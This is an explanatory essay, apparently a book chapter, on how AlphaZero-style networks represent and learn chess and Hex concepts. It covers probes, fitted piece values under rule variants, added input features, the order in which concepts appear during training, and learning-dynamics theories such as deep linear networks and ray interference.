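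The network may also value material differently from Stockfish. *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan about AlphaZero's games, suggested that it does so for material imbalances, and McGrath and colleagues regard the falling probe score as evidence for this. But different values alone don't explain why early layers predict Stockfish's score well, so what the layers encode must also change. For example, an early layer might keep the differences in rooks and pawns in separate activations, which a probe can combine using Stockfish's weights or any others. If a later layer keeps only a total computed with the network's own weights, the probe can no longer recover Stockfish's total exactly. The sparsity penalty could also lower the scores if later layers spread the same information over more activations.

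The rise in probe accuracy for the simple material difference limits all of these explanations. If Stockfish's material score is simple material plus a remainder for phase and position, a layer that encodes simple material well must also predict part of Stockfish's score. How much it predicts depends on the remainder's share of the variation, which could be large in human games because the players have equal material in so many positions. Researchers could test this by probing for the remainder alone. If accuracy for the remainder falls sharply in the later layers while accuracy for simple material keeps rising, the network has discarded Stockfish's adjustments for phase and position but still encodes the simple material difference.

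The policy and value heads receive only the trunk's final activations, so material can influence the value prediction only if some information about it reaches the last layer. McGrath and colleagues remark that these quantities do not feed directly into the outputs. This is plausible for Stockfish's particular scores, but it cannot be true of material in general.

Another approach is to examine which moves each layer favours. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, derives move probabilities from every layer and calculates the average change those moves would make to Stockfish's scores, including material and imbalance. A layer can favour moves that win material even if a linear probe cannot predict the material score from its activations, so this measure could help show whether the network has discarded information or re-encoded it.

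### Piece values in the value head

To estimate how much each type of piece matters to the value head, McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's output from piece counts alone:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

Here v is the value head's prediction, and c lists the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens between the player to move and the opponent. The weights w and the constant b are fitted separately for each checkpoint. The value head also ends in a tanh, so its output has the same range as the formula.

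McGrath and colleagues chose w and b to minimise the average absolute error over positions from human games, using samples of the same size as for the probes. They left out positions in which all five differences were zero, because the formula then predicts tanh(b) whatever the weights are.

The absolute error, also called L1 loss, measures the size of the prediction errors, whereas the L1 penalty on the probes measures the size of the weights. McGrath and colleagues chose absolute error because squared error systematically underestimated the piece weights. They don't explain why, but unfinished exchanges are a plausible cause. Suppose a player is a queen ahead in ten positions. The value head predicts 0.9 in eight of them and 0 in the other two, where the opponent is about to recapture. The single prediction that minimises the squared error is the average, 0.72, and the one that minimises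 the absolute error is the median, 0.9. Inverting the tanh gives a queen weight of 0.91 from the average and 1.47 from the median.

After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the values in chess books, which are about three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Nobody had given these numbers to the network or built them into the formula.

An example with invented weights shows how the formula works. Let a pawn have a weight of 0.2, a knight or bishop 0.6, a rook 1.0 and a queen 1.8, and let b be zero. Suppose that the player to move has a rook where the opponent has a bishop and a pawn, and that everything else is equal. The differences are +1 rook, −1 bishop and −1 pawn, so

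w·c = 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2

and the predicted value is tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.20. This would be the average result if players in such positions won 35% of their games, drew 50% and lost 15%.

| Advantage of the player to move | w·c | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| One pawn | 0.2 | 0.197 |
| A rook for a bishop and a pawn | 0.2 | 0.197 |
| One knight | 0.6 | 0.537 |
| One queen | 1.8 | 0.947 |
| One queen and one pawn | 2.0 | 0.964 |

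The first extra pawn raises the predicted value by 0.197, but another pawn adds only 0.017 for a player who is already a queen ahead. The conventional piece values don't show this because they give only the ratios between the weights. Doubling all the weights would still leave a queen worth nine pawns, but it would raise the predicted value of a one-pawn lead from 0.197 to 0.380. The ratios also mean little when all the weights are close to zero, as they would be in a network that does not yet take material into account.

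### What a fitted weight means

A fitted weight describes how the network's prediction varies with the number of pieces across a particular set of positions. The network doesn't have to contain a single number for the value of a rook, and many different computations could produce the same fitted weights.

A piece's fitted weight also differs from the effect of adding or removing that piece. Strong players sometimes give up a pawn to attack the king or to develop their pieces faster. In a database of their games, the player who is a pawn down often has something in return, so the value head may rate the position as equal. This lowers the fitted weight of a pawn. Removing a pawn and changing nothing else would usually lower the player's evaluation by more than that weight. Measuring this effect requires changing the input and running the network again.

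Each weight is also an average over very different positions. A knight tends to be stronger when pawns block the long lines that bishops need, and two bishops together are usually worth more than twice a single one. The formula has no term for either effect, so the knight and bishop weights average over both. The weights can therefore be close to the conventional ones even if the network's assessment of a piece depends heavily on the position.

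McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. They first divided each score by its standard deviation so that scores measured in larger units would not receive smaller weights. Material is the first of the six to gain a substantial weight during training. Space receives a comparatively low weight, and imbalance receives a slightly negative one that contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

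The formula already includes material, which overlaps with imbalance, so the negative weight for imbalance reflects only what imbalance adds once the other five scores are known. It does not mean that the network rates a position lower for having two bishops. The negative weight is consistent with the fall in the probe score for imbalance in later layers. Both results depend on Stockfish's definition of imbalance, so the network could still evaluate unusual combinations of pieces in its own way.

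### Piece values under different rules

If the network learns piece values from game results, different rules should lead to different values. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) estimated the values for classical chess and each of the nine variants in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, the technical report behind *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*. They wanted to find out what the variants would be like for human players.

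They used nearly the same formula as McGrath and colleagues later did, but fitted it to the results of games, z, instead of the value head's predictions. For each variant, AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. The weights minimised the average of

(z − tanh(w·d))²

where d contains the five piece differences and a 1 for the constant. At the minimum, the derivative for each weight is zero:

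E[(z − g)(1 − g²)dᵢ] = 0

Here g is the formula's prediction and dᵢ is the difference in pieces of type i. If the formula tended to underrate positions with an extra knight, this average would be positive for knights, and a larger knight weight would reduce the error. The fitted weights therefore don't systematically overrate or underrate any type of piece.

Tomašev and colleagues divided all the weights by the pawn's. The table gives their results for classical chess and five of the variants.

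| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Pawns move only one square at a time | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate is a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can move back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can move two squares from anywhere ("Torpedo") | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

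The values for classical chess are close to those that people use. One common system values the knight, bishop, rook and queen at 3, 3, 5 and 9 pawns, and another at 3.25, 3.25, 5 and 9.75. The network's value for the rook is slightly above the usual range of 4.5 to 5.5. Tomašev and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the values for the variants, which people have no experience playing, are also approximately right.

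Piece values in pawn-sideways chess differ most from those in classical chess. The other pieces' values are lower mostly because the pawn, which is the unit of measurement, is stronger. A pawn is worth 0.33 knights in classical chess and 0.56 knights when it can move sideways, while the queen's value rises only from 3.1 to 3.3 knights. AlphaZero's play under these rules agrees with the estimates. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* notes that AlphaZero often rated two pawns as a good return for a knight or bishop, which would normally be a bad exchange in classical chess.

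When stalemate counts as a win, every piece moves as before, but the knight, bishop, rook and queen are each worth fewer pawns than in classical chess. In classical chess, a king and pawn often cannot beat a lone king because the defender escapes through stalemate. The extra pawn would win more often under the new rule, which could explain why pawns gain value relative to the other pieces. The change is small, and Tomašev and colleagues list this variant among those with piece values similar to classical chess.

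When pawns can move only one square at a time, the knight, bishop and rook are worth slightly less than in classical chess, and only the queen is worth slightly more. If mobility alone determined the values, slower pawns should make all of these pieces worth more pawns. The estimates come without margins of error, so differences this small may be due to chance.

These weights also reflect how AlphaZero plays. An extra piece is worth more to a player who knows how to use it, and AlphaZero's games are typically longer than human ones. Tomašev and colleagues also used squared error, which McGrath and colleagues found to underestimate piece weights when they fitted the value head. If it reduced all the weights by the same factor, the effect would cancel when Tomašev and colleagues divided by the pawn's weight. Their method shows that the same training procedure leads to play with different piece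 values when only the rules change. It doesn't show how the networks store these values, because it doesn't examine their activations.

### Adding material to the input

In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) improved an AlphaZero-style program by adding features like the difference in material to its input, even though a network can compute that difference from the piece planes. Together with a new value head, these features raised the program's strength by up to 180 points on the Elo rating scale used in chess. A lead of 180 points corresponds to an expected score of about 74% against the weaker program.

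Their original input had 39 planes. They removed two, which gave the colour of the player to move and the number of moves so far, and added fifteen:

- the difference between the players' counts for each of five piece types (five planes)
- the number of pieces of each of these types that the player to move has (five planes)
- all the pieces of each player, regardless of type (two planes)
- the pieces that are giving check (one plane)
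- a chessboard pattern that marks the colour of each square (one plane)
- whether each player's only bishop is on the opposite colour to the other's (one plane)

All of these features can be derived from the existing planes or from the geometry of the board. Czech and colleagues argue that they help because the network no longer has to compute them. For example, each of the five material-difference planes repeats a single number on all 64 squares, so every filter has access to the material balance for the whole board from the first layer instead of several layers later.

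The new value head predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, as Leela's does, as well as the number of plies left in the game. The usual value is then the probability of a win minus that of a loss. The loss becomes

−α(tᵀ log q) − πᵀ log p + β(n − m)² + c‖θ‖²

where t marks the actual result, q contains the three predicted probabilities, n is the actual number of remaining plies and m is the predicted number. The constants α and β set the weight of the two new terms. Unlike a single value, this head can distinguish a dead draw from an even chance of winning and losing.

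Czech and colleagues also tested the two changes separately:

| Change | Gain in Elo | Value loss before | Value loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input planes | 96.7 ± 30.4 | 0.4448 | 0.4371 |
| New value head | 33.2 ± 19.0 | 0.4406 | 0.4356 |

The new planes accounted for most of the gain in the separate tests. The separate gains add up to 130 Elo, compared with 180 in the combined test. However, the separate tests appear to use a different network, because their results match those of an 18-block convolutional network described elsewhere in the paper. The difference therefore does not prove that the two changes reinforce each other.

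The new planes improved predictions of game results more clearly than predictions of moves. The network predicted the human player's move in 58.63% of positions with the old input and 58.67% with the new one, a difference well within the variation between training runs. This pattern is what one would expect if the planes mainly helped the network judge who is ahead.

Material's share of the gain is less clear. Czech and colleagues added and removed all the planes together, so the 96.7 Elo gain applies to the whole set. They compared the planes using integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes a reference input into the real one and adds up the output's derivatives along the way. Among the new features, the two planes showing all of each player's pieces had the most influence. These planes mark where pieces stand but don't distinguish a queen from a pawn. They could help the network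 find blocked lines, or serve as a crude piece count. A large influence on the output also does not prove that a plane made the program stronger, because the network may have replaced one source of the same information with another.

Two features of the training limit the comparison with AlphaZero. The networks learned from more than a million games between strong human players instead of from self-play. The value part of the loss also had a weight of only 0.01, to prevent overfitting, whereas AlphaZero weights the value and policy parts equally. The weaker signal from game results may have made it harder for the networks to learn to measure material themselves, so the ready-made planes may have helped them more than they would help AlphaZero. The combined changes also improved play in the chess variants crazyhouse and atomic chess, but by less than in standard chess.

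The new inputs did not prevent the network from relying too heavily on material. Czech and colleagues examined 20 endgames in which each player has one bishop and the bishops move on squares of opposite colours. Such endgames are often drawn even if one side is a pawn or two ahead, because the defender can block the pawns on squares that the other bishop cannot attack. A draw has a value of 0, but the standard network's predictions for the 15 drawn positions were off by an average of 0.447. With the new inputs and value head, the average error fell to 0.399, although the predictions improved in only eight of the 15 positions.

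In one of these endgames, played in 1971, N. Miller was two pawns down as White against A. Saidy and resigned in a drawn position. The standard network rated the position at −0.49 for White and the modified one at −0.23. The invented weights from the earlier example would give tanh(−0.4) ≈ −0.38. The modified network penalizes White less for the two missing pawns than this formula does, but it still counts them as a disadvantage.

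### Games in which the count says little

Piece counts are as easy to compute in other board games as in chess, but they do not always predict who will win. In Hex, players take turns placing pieces that never leave the board, so the difference in piece count depends only on who started. For the player to move, it is 0 if that player started and −1 if the opponent did.

A probe could perfectly predict the difference in piece counts from a network trained on Hex, but the difference would be useless for comparing two positions with the same player to move. In the formula for piece values, the constant b and the weight of a piece could together express only the average advantage or disadvantage of moving first. Positions with identical counts can be won or lost depending on whether the pieces connect. The concepts that Lovering and colleagues studied, such as the bridge, therefore concern connections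 rather than counts.

Othello falls between chess and Hex. The player with more discs at the end wins, so the sign of the disc difference in the final position gives the result. Earlier in the game, the difference is a poor guide because discs change colour. A move that flips six discs changes the difference by 13, because the player gains seven discs (the new one and the six flipped) and the opponent loses six. Experienced players often prefer to have fewer discs in the middlegame, since having many exposed discs tends to give the opponent more moves and leave the player with fewer good moves.

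In Othello, no single weight for the difference in discs works throughout the game, because the weight would have to be close to zero or even negative in the middlegame and strongly positive in the last few moves. A network learning from game results would therefore need to combine the difference with the number of empty squares left. In chess, by contrast, an extra queen is an advantage at almost any point in the game.

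## When concepts appear in training, and the part search plays

Many of the chess concepts found in AlphaZero's network begin to appear within the first 6% of its training. McGrath and colleagues estimated when each one appears by fitting the same probes and formulas to checkpoints from a run of one million steps. Material starts to predict the value head's output at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility start to do so from about 32,000. The policy head learns the standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

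### The order in chess

| Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The value head learns most of what it will learn about the importance of material |
| From 16,000 | Probes begin to predict Stockfish's total evaluation |
| 25,000–60,000 | The policy head adopts standard opening moves |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility help to predict the value head's output, and probe scores for many concepts rise |
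| 128,000 | Piece weights are close to the conventional values, and the probe score for Stockfish's total evaluation levels off |

These dates make the order of material and mobility look clearer than it is. McGrath and colleagues also write that the value head gradually takes mobility into account between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the same period in which it learns the importance of material.

The learning rate is highest for the first 100,000 training steps, then drops to a tenth of that. The piece weights and the probe score for Stockfish's evaluation settle soon after this drop, so they may have levelled off partly because the lower rate slowed changes throughout the network.

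The network's opening preferences change abruptly during training. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy head gives White's 20 possible first moves roughly equal probabilities. It then shifts to 1. e4, the two-square advance of the king's pawn, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run. The combined probability of the four main replies to 1. e4 starts at a fifth and soon rises to four fifths. Some moves become more likely only temporarily. After 1. e4 e5, the probabilities of both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 begin to rise, but that of 2. d4 then falls almost as quickly as it rose.

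McGrath and colleagues suggest that good opening moves bring a tangible advantage only once the network has learned enough about piece values. This is plausible because a strong first move and a weak one, such as 1. f3, leave the same pieces on the board. The difference appears several moves later, when one player can win a pawn or a piece, and a network that ignores material would not evaluate that gain as an advantage.

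AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed during training, while the range played by humans widened over time. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 4.32 bits when all 20 moves are equally likely and 0 when the same move is always chosen. The policy head's entropy fell from 4.32 bits to between 2.76 and 3.02 in three training runs. In the 135 recorded games from before 1800, most of which began with 1. e4, the entropy was 0.33 bits. It had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play by the end of the twentieth century. The opposite trends are clear, but the final levels are hard to compare because the random noise in self-play keeps some probability on every move.

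In Go, openings appeared in an order closer to a human player's. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from beginners' to advanced joseki, the standard sequences of moves in a corner of the board. The program preferred different sequences at different stages of training and replaced some with better ones after a few more hours.

### Kramnik's comparison of checkpoints

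Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author of the study, examined a random sample of 100 games from each of three pairings of checkpoints. He described the differences in play before he saw the study's other measurements.

- **16,000 against 32,000 steps.** The earlier version had only a crude sense of what pieces are worth. It misjudged material in complicated positions, entered bad exchanges and lost. The later version judged material well enough to profit from these mistakes.
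- **32,000 against 64,000 steps.** The main difference was king safety. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. The later version also seemed somewhat stronger in every other respect.
- **64,000 against 128,000 steps.** The later version was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted material that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material. The two versions differed less in quiet positions and endgames.

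Kramnik's account agrees with the fitted formulas, in which material gains weight before king safety does. This agreement is useful because a formula fitted to the value head could show a change that doesn't affect play, and Kramnik saw the effect in the games. But he compared only four checkpoints, so he could only place a change somewhere between two of them.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero acquired tactical skills, such as winning material by force, before positional ones, which concern slower, longer-lasting advantages. To test this, he chose ten sharp opening lines and ten quiet ones, all theoretically equal for both players. Successive checkpoints played 100 games from each line, at about one second per move.

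| Pairing and type of opening | Later version won | Drew | Lost | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 v. 64,000, tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 v. 64,000, positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 v. 128,000, tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 v. 128,000, positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later version gained slightly more in tactical openings, by 22 and 29 Elo points. If the games are independent, the standard errors of these two gaps are roughly 18 and 12 points, so the first could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because each set of 1,000 games began from only ten lines. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence and say it has other possible explanations.

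They also propose a reason why positional skill might come later. A search with a fixed number of simulations can look further ahead when the policy head rules out more moves. As a rough illustration, 800 simulations spread evenly over every line would not quite cover two plies with 30 plausible moves per turn (30² = 900), but would cover six plies with three (3⁶ = 729). A search early in training may be deep enough to find a tactic that wins a piece in two moves, but the benefit of a better pawn structure may appear only after many more.

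### What changes from one run to another

McGrath and colleagues repeated all their probes on a second training run that started from different random weights. Concepts developed in much the same way, so the order in which they appear probably doesn't depend on the starting weights. It could still depend on the training settings, which both runs shared. One such setting is how often a newer copy of the network takes over generating games, which has happened 25 times by step 25,000. McGrath and colleagues expect that faster or slower replacement would change when standard openings appear.

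Runs can also end with different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, Black has two main replies. The Berlin defence develops the other knight with 3...Nf6, and the traditional 3...a6 attacks White's bishop with a pawn. The table gives the policy head's probabilities after one million steps in four runs.

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
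|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on one reply and two on the other, and none divided its probability evenly between them. McGrath and colleagues are not surprised, because there is no major theoretical difference between the two moves. Human players long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse, until Kramnik made it popular at the highest level. The runs that settled on it did so soon after they had mastered basic concepts.

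How the search divides its simulations may explain why a preference persists. When two moves lead to equally good positions, the search visits them roughly in proportion to the probabilities from the policy head. The policy head then trains on those visits, which reinforces the existing preference instead of evening out the probabilities. A small early advantage for one move, due to chance or a slight error in the value head, could therefore last. When a piece is left hanging, capturing it leads to a much better position than ignoring it, so every run should learn to capture it.

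### Why strong relationships may be learned first

Material is a simple function of the input and, between competent players, one of the best predictors of the result. In one theory, the strength of such a relationship determines how soon a network learns it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which have hidden layers but no ReLUs or other nonlinear functions. Such a network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has, but the hidden layers change how it learns because the output depends on products of weights from different layers.

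Saxe and colleagues broke the relationship between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output and has a strength s, which measures how strongly the two are correlated. (The mathematical tool is the singular value decomposition of the matrix of correlations.) Let a be the size of the weights from the input pattern to the hidden layer and b the size of those from the hidden layer to the output pattern. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and suitable starting weights, the modes don't affect one another, and gradient descent gives

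τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product u is the part of the relationship that the network has learned so far, and it ends at s. At first u is tiny, so learning is slow even though the error is large. Growth speeds up as u increases and slows down again as u approaches s, which produces an S-shaped curve. The time to get from u₀ to a later value u is

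t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

Apart from the logarithm, this time is proportional to 1/s.

In an invented example, a network has two inputs and two outputs. The first input, the material balance, has a correlation of 0.6 with the first output, the result of the game. The second input, how exposed the player's king is, has a correlation of 0.2 with the second output, the score for castling. There are no other correlations. Both modes start at u₀ = 0.001, and the table shows how much of each relationship the network has learned.

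| Time (in units of τ) | Material and result (s = 0.6) | Exposed king and castling (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 22% |
| 15 | 100% | 67% |
| 20 | 100% | 94% |

The network has learned half of the stronger relationship after 5.3 units of time and half of the weaker one after 13.2. The ratio of these times is 2.5 instead of 3 because of the logarithm. At time 10, the network has learned almost all of the stronger relationship but less than a quarter of the weaker one, although both were in the data from the start.

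Without a hidden layer, the equation would be τ dw/dt = s − w for a single weight w. The network would learn half of each relationship in the same time, 0.69 units, regardless of the relationship's strength. The two curves are therefore separate because of depth. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth affects the course of learning.

The same theory has been an influential account of how people acquire concepts. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) used deep linear networks to model how children learn about things and their properties. The review *Neural networks* (2023) says the model qualitatively reproduces several known patterns, including progressive differentiation, in which a learner makes broad distinctions before finer ones.

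It is much less certain whether this applies to AlphaZero. Saxe and colleagues found that a network with tanh units followed nearly the same curves as a linear one on an artificial task with 32 items, but they warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

The chess timeline also differs from the example because material and king safety both help predict a single output, the value. A linear network with one output has only one mode, which combines all the inputs that predict that output. If material and king safety were uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the network would have learned the same percentage of both relationships at any point in training, even if material were three times as predictive. The linear theory alone therefore doesn't explain why the value head uses material first.

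A more likely reason is that king safety is harder to compute. A single layer can assign a value to every piece, but assessing an attack on the king depends on which squares around it the opposing pieces can reach. The trunk must develop these intermediate features before the value head can use them. The policy head adds thousands of move outputs and therefore many more modes, which may also develop at different times.

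### When the data change during training

Saxe and colleagues' theory assumes fixed training data, but AlphaZero's games change as its network improves, so the strength of a relationship in the data can change too. In games between random players, an extra queen may have little effect on the result because the player who has it can't use it well. The correlation between material and results should therefore increase once the program begins to capture undefended pieces and give checkmate. Similarly, an exposed king becomes a serious disadvantage only when the opponent can attack it effectively.

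This idea is easy to add to the equation. While u is small, s − u is nearly s, and the solution is approximately

u(t) ≈ u₀ exp((2/τ) ∫₀ᵗ s(t′) dt′)

The network starts to learn a relationship once the relationship's strength, summed over training so far, is large enough. If the weaker relationship in the example were absent for the first ten units of time and then appeared at full strength, the network would have learned half of it at time 23.2 instead of 13.2. The point in training when a concept appears in a self-play network may therefore reflect both how difficult the concept is and when the games began to depend on it.

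Kramnik's comparison suggests such a sequence. The version at 64,000 steps sacrificed material for attacks that the version at 32,000 underestimated. Later training games presumably contained more of these attacks, and by 128,000 steps the network could judge them better. To test this directly, researchers could train new networks on a fixed set of games from the end of the run. If the networks still learned king safety after material, changes in the data could not explain the order.

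There is some evidence that the choice of games affects how fast the network learns. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes how KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, starts some of its self-play games from intermediate positions instead of an empty board. This speeds up training, especially early on. But the comparison is of playing strength, not of when particular concepts appear.

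### Ray interference

Learners that generate their own data can also stop improving for long periods. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, attribute these plateaus to two conditions together. One is interference, in which improving one skill makes another worse because both depend on the same weights. The other is that learning depends on current performance, since a learner that is bad at a skill produces few useful examples of it.

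Their simplest case has two situations and two actions. Action 1 is correct in the first situation, and action 2 in the second. The learner has one weight for each situation and a third that makes action 1 more likely in both, so raising it helps in the first situation and hurts in the second. It learns only from its own rewarded choices. Let J₁ and J₂ be its probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, and let aₖ = Jₖ(1 − Jₖ). On average, the probabilities change at the rates

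dJ₁/dt = a₁(2a₁ − a₂) and dJ₂/dt = a₂(2a₂ − a₁)

The term with the factor 2 is the effect of learning about that situation, and the negative term is the interference from the other situation.

Suppose the learner is right 30% of the time in the first situation and 5% in the second. Then a₁ = 0.21 and a₂ = 0.0475, so J₁ rises at a rate of 0.078 and J₂ falls at a rate of 0.005. The weaker skill gets worse even though it has more room for improvement. If the probabilities later reach 99% and 1%, total performance improves at a rate of only 0.0002, because the learner has almost nothing left to learn in the first situation and almost never makes the choice it would learn from in the second.

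If the learner is instead given the correct action every time, J₂ rises at a rate of 0.0195 from the same point, about 200 times as fast as before. The plateau disappears even though the interference is unchanged. With eight situations instead of two, Schaul and colleagues found that learning curves often looked like staircases, with one skill learned at each step and each plateau much longer than the last.

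AlphaZero meets both conditions to some extent, because its trunk serves many purposes and its games depend on its current skill. But its policy head learns to match the search's probabilities, which can favour a move that the head itself gave a probability of only 1%. In this respect its training resembles the version with correct answers, although the search can be wrong. Random noise makes up a quarter of the probabilities at the start of each search, which weakens the coupling further. Schaul and colleagues show that choosing one action in ten at random is enough for their learner to make progress on a skill it hardly has.

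The published learning curves don't show whether ray interference affects AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* reports that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting seen in earlier programs, but Schaul and colleagues note that a learner can acquire skills one at a time without a visible plateau. The flat period before AlphaZero adopts standard openings is not good evidence of interference either, because other things were improving at the time. Schaul and colleagues recommend checking whether progress on one skill stalls while another improves, and whether the stall disappears when the data are held fixed.

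These plateaus look like those of deep linear networks, but the causes differ. In a linear network, learning about one mode need not undo what the network has learned about another, and poor performance does not reduce the supply of useful data.

### The Hex study

Testing the search and the network at the same checkpoints can show which acquires a concept first. Lovering and colleagues did this for Hex, using 21 checkpoints. Their main agent, which the researcher Andy Jones had trained, plays on a 9×9 board. Its network has eight layers of 512 units, and its search uses 64 simulations per move.

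They chose nine concepts from guides for human players. Seven help a player to connect pieces:

- The bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span are patterns in the interior of the board. They contain enough ways to connect that the opponent cannot block them all.
- Edge templates guarantee a connection from a piece to one side of the board.
- Ladders are races in which one player keeps advancing along a row and the other keeps blocking. In a "bottleneck" the blocker succeeds, and in an "escape" a piece further along the row lets the attacker through.

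The remaining two concepts describe cells that neither player should fill. A piece of either colour in a dead cell cannot affect the result. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player, because if the opponent places a piece there, that player can respond with a move that makes it useless.

Lovering and colleagues used linear probes to measure how well each layer encoded these patterns, and a second set of tests to measure whether the agent could use them. For each of the seven connecting concepts, they built 100 boards on which the player had to use the pattern correctly or lose. They connected the pattern to the player's two edges and gave the opponent a chain that would win if the player made a mistake. In the test for the bridge, the opponent enters one of the two cells that link the pieces, and the player must take the other.

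The forced wins were necessary because the agent doesn't try to win quickly. In one self-play position with a certain win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. On an ordinary board, such a delay would look as if the agent didn't know the pattern. Pass rates were indeed lower when the opponent posed no immediate threat.

Lovering and colleagues applied the tests to the moves chosen with search and to those the policy head chose without it. The pass rate began to rise earlier with search than without it. Both rates improved about halfway through training, and by the end the agent could use all seven connecting concepts to win. Test results also began to improve before probe accuracy did, although both levelled off near the end of training. Ladders were an exception, because they lie along the edges in so few arrangements that probes could detect them easily from the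 start.

The policy head made some progress before it began to pass the tests. It passes a test only if it chooses the right move, so a rise in that move's probability from 1% to 30% might not change the result. Lovering and colleagues therefore also counted how often the right move's score was at least one standard deviation above the average, and this share rose earlier than the pass rate. The network also has to learn which cells are neighbours, because its first layer receives the cells as a plain list. Lovering and colleagues considered whether it learned this before anything else, and found that it did so at roughly the same time as it learned the other concepts, and only after the first gains in play. The agent thus showed no sign of learning simple facts before complicated ones.

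This differs from the chess results, where the network learns material first. The comparison is loose, because Lovering and colleagues tested patterns of similar difficulty, while the chess concepts range from counting pieces to assessing an attack.

The order in which search, the policy head and the probes improved is suggestive, but the measurements are not fully comparable. Lovering and colleagues dated each improvement to the point where the measure had risen 5% over its starting level, and a 5% rise in passes may be easier to reach than a 5% rise in probe accuracy. The probes also had to recognise patterns on boards where those patterns did not decide the game. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the order does not establish a causal relationship between the representation and the play.

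### Early layers, late layers and pointless moves

The layer where probes best detected a Hex pattern depended on the pattern's surroundings. Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win, as with a bridge that completes a chain between the player's edges. A bridge in the middle of the board, unconnected to the edges, is long-term. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the last layers. By the end of training, they detected long-term concepts best in the middle layers. Networks with only two or four layers showed the same tendency.

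Lovering and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Recognising a winning chain requires information from the whole board, which may take more layers to combine. A winning pattern also directly determines the next move, so the network may need it close to the policy head. They see a similar pattern in chess, where probes could predict check best in later layers and material imbalance best in earlier ones. They call this grouping informal, and material imbalance could also be hard to predict in later layers for the reasons given in the discussion of piece values.

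The agent only partly learned about dead and captured cells. In the tests for these two concepts, it played on from a given board and failed if it filled the useless cell. At the end of training, it still failed about a quarter of the tests, and probes detected these concepts less well than most others. In a won position, filling a dead cell doesn't change the result, so the search may give such a move a high probability, and the policy head then learns to play it. A concept that people find useful and can prove correct doesn't necessarily become prominent in the network if ignoring it doesn't change the result.

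### How the results of search enter the network

Search can find a good move before the network has any feature that identifies it. On a test board for the bridge, the correct move completes the chain and wins at once, so a search that tries the move detects the win by applying the rules. The search must still try the move and visit it often, which depends on the policy and value heads. This may be why even the search did not begin to improve until about halfway through training.

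*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes how search corrects the network's initial move probabilities, since a promising move may turn out to have a strong reply and an unlikely one may lead to a better position. It also cautions that a search that uses little compute and mostly reproduces those probabilities teaches the policy head little. The useful information is the difference between the probabilities before and after the search.

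To copy this difference, the network needs to distinguish the positions where a move works from those where it doesn't. Suppose a certain capture is possible in many positions. In a quarter of them it wins a piece, and the search gives it a probability of 0.6. In the rest an opposing piece can recapture, and the search gives it 0.02. A policy head that can't distinguish the two kinds of position does best by always predicting the average, 0.165. Its loss is then 0.448 nats, counting only the choice between this capture and all other moves.

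A trunk feature that records whether the target is defended would let the policy head predict 0.6 in one kind of position and 0.02 in the other. Because the search's choices depend on whether the piece is defended, this would lower the average loss in such positions by about 0.21 nats, to 0.242 nats. Backpropagation therefore strengthens the feature.

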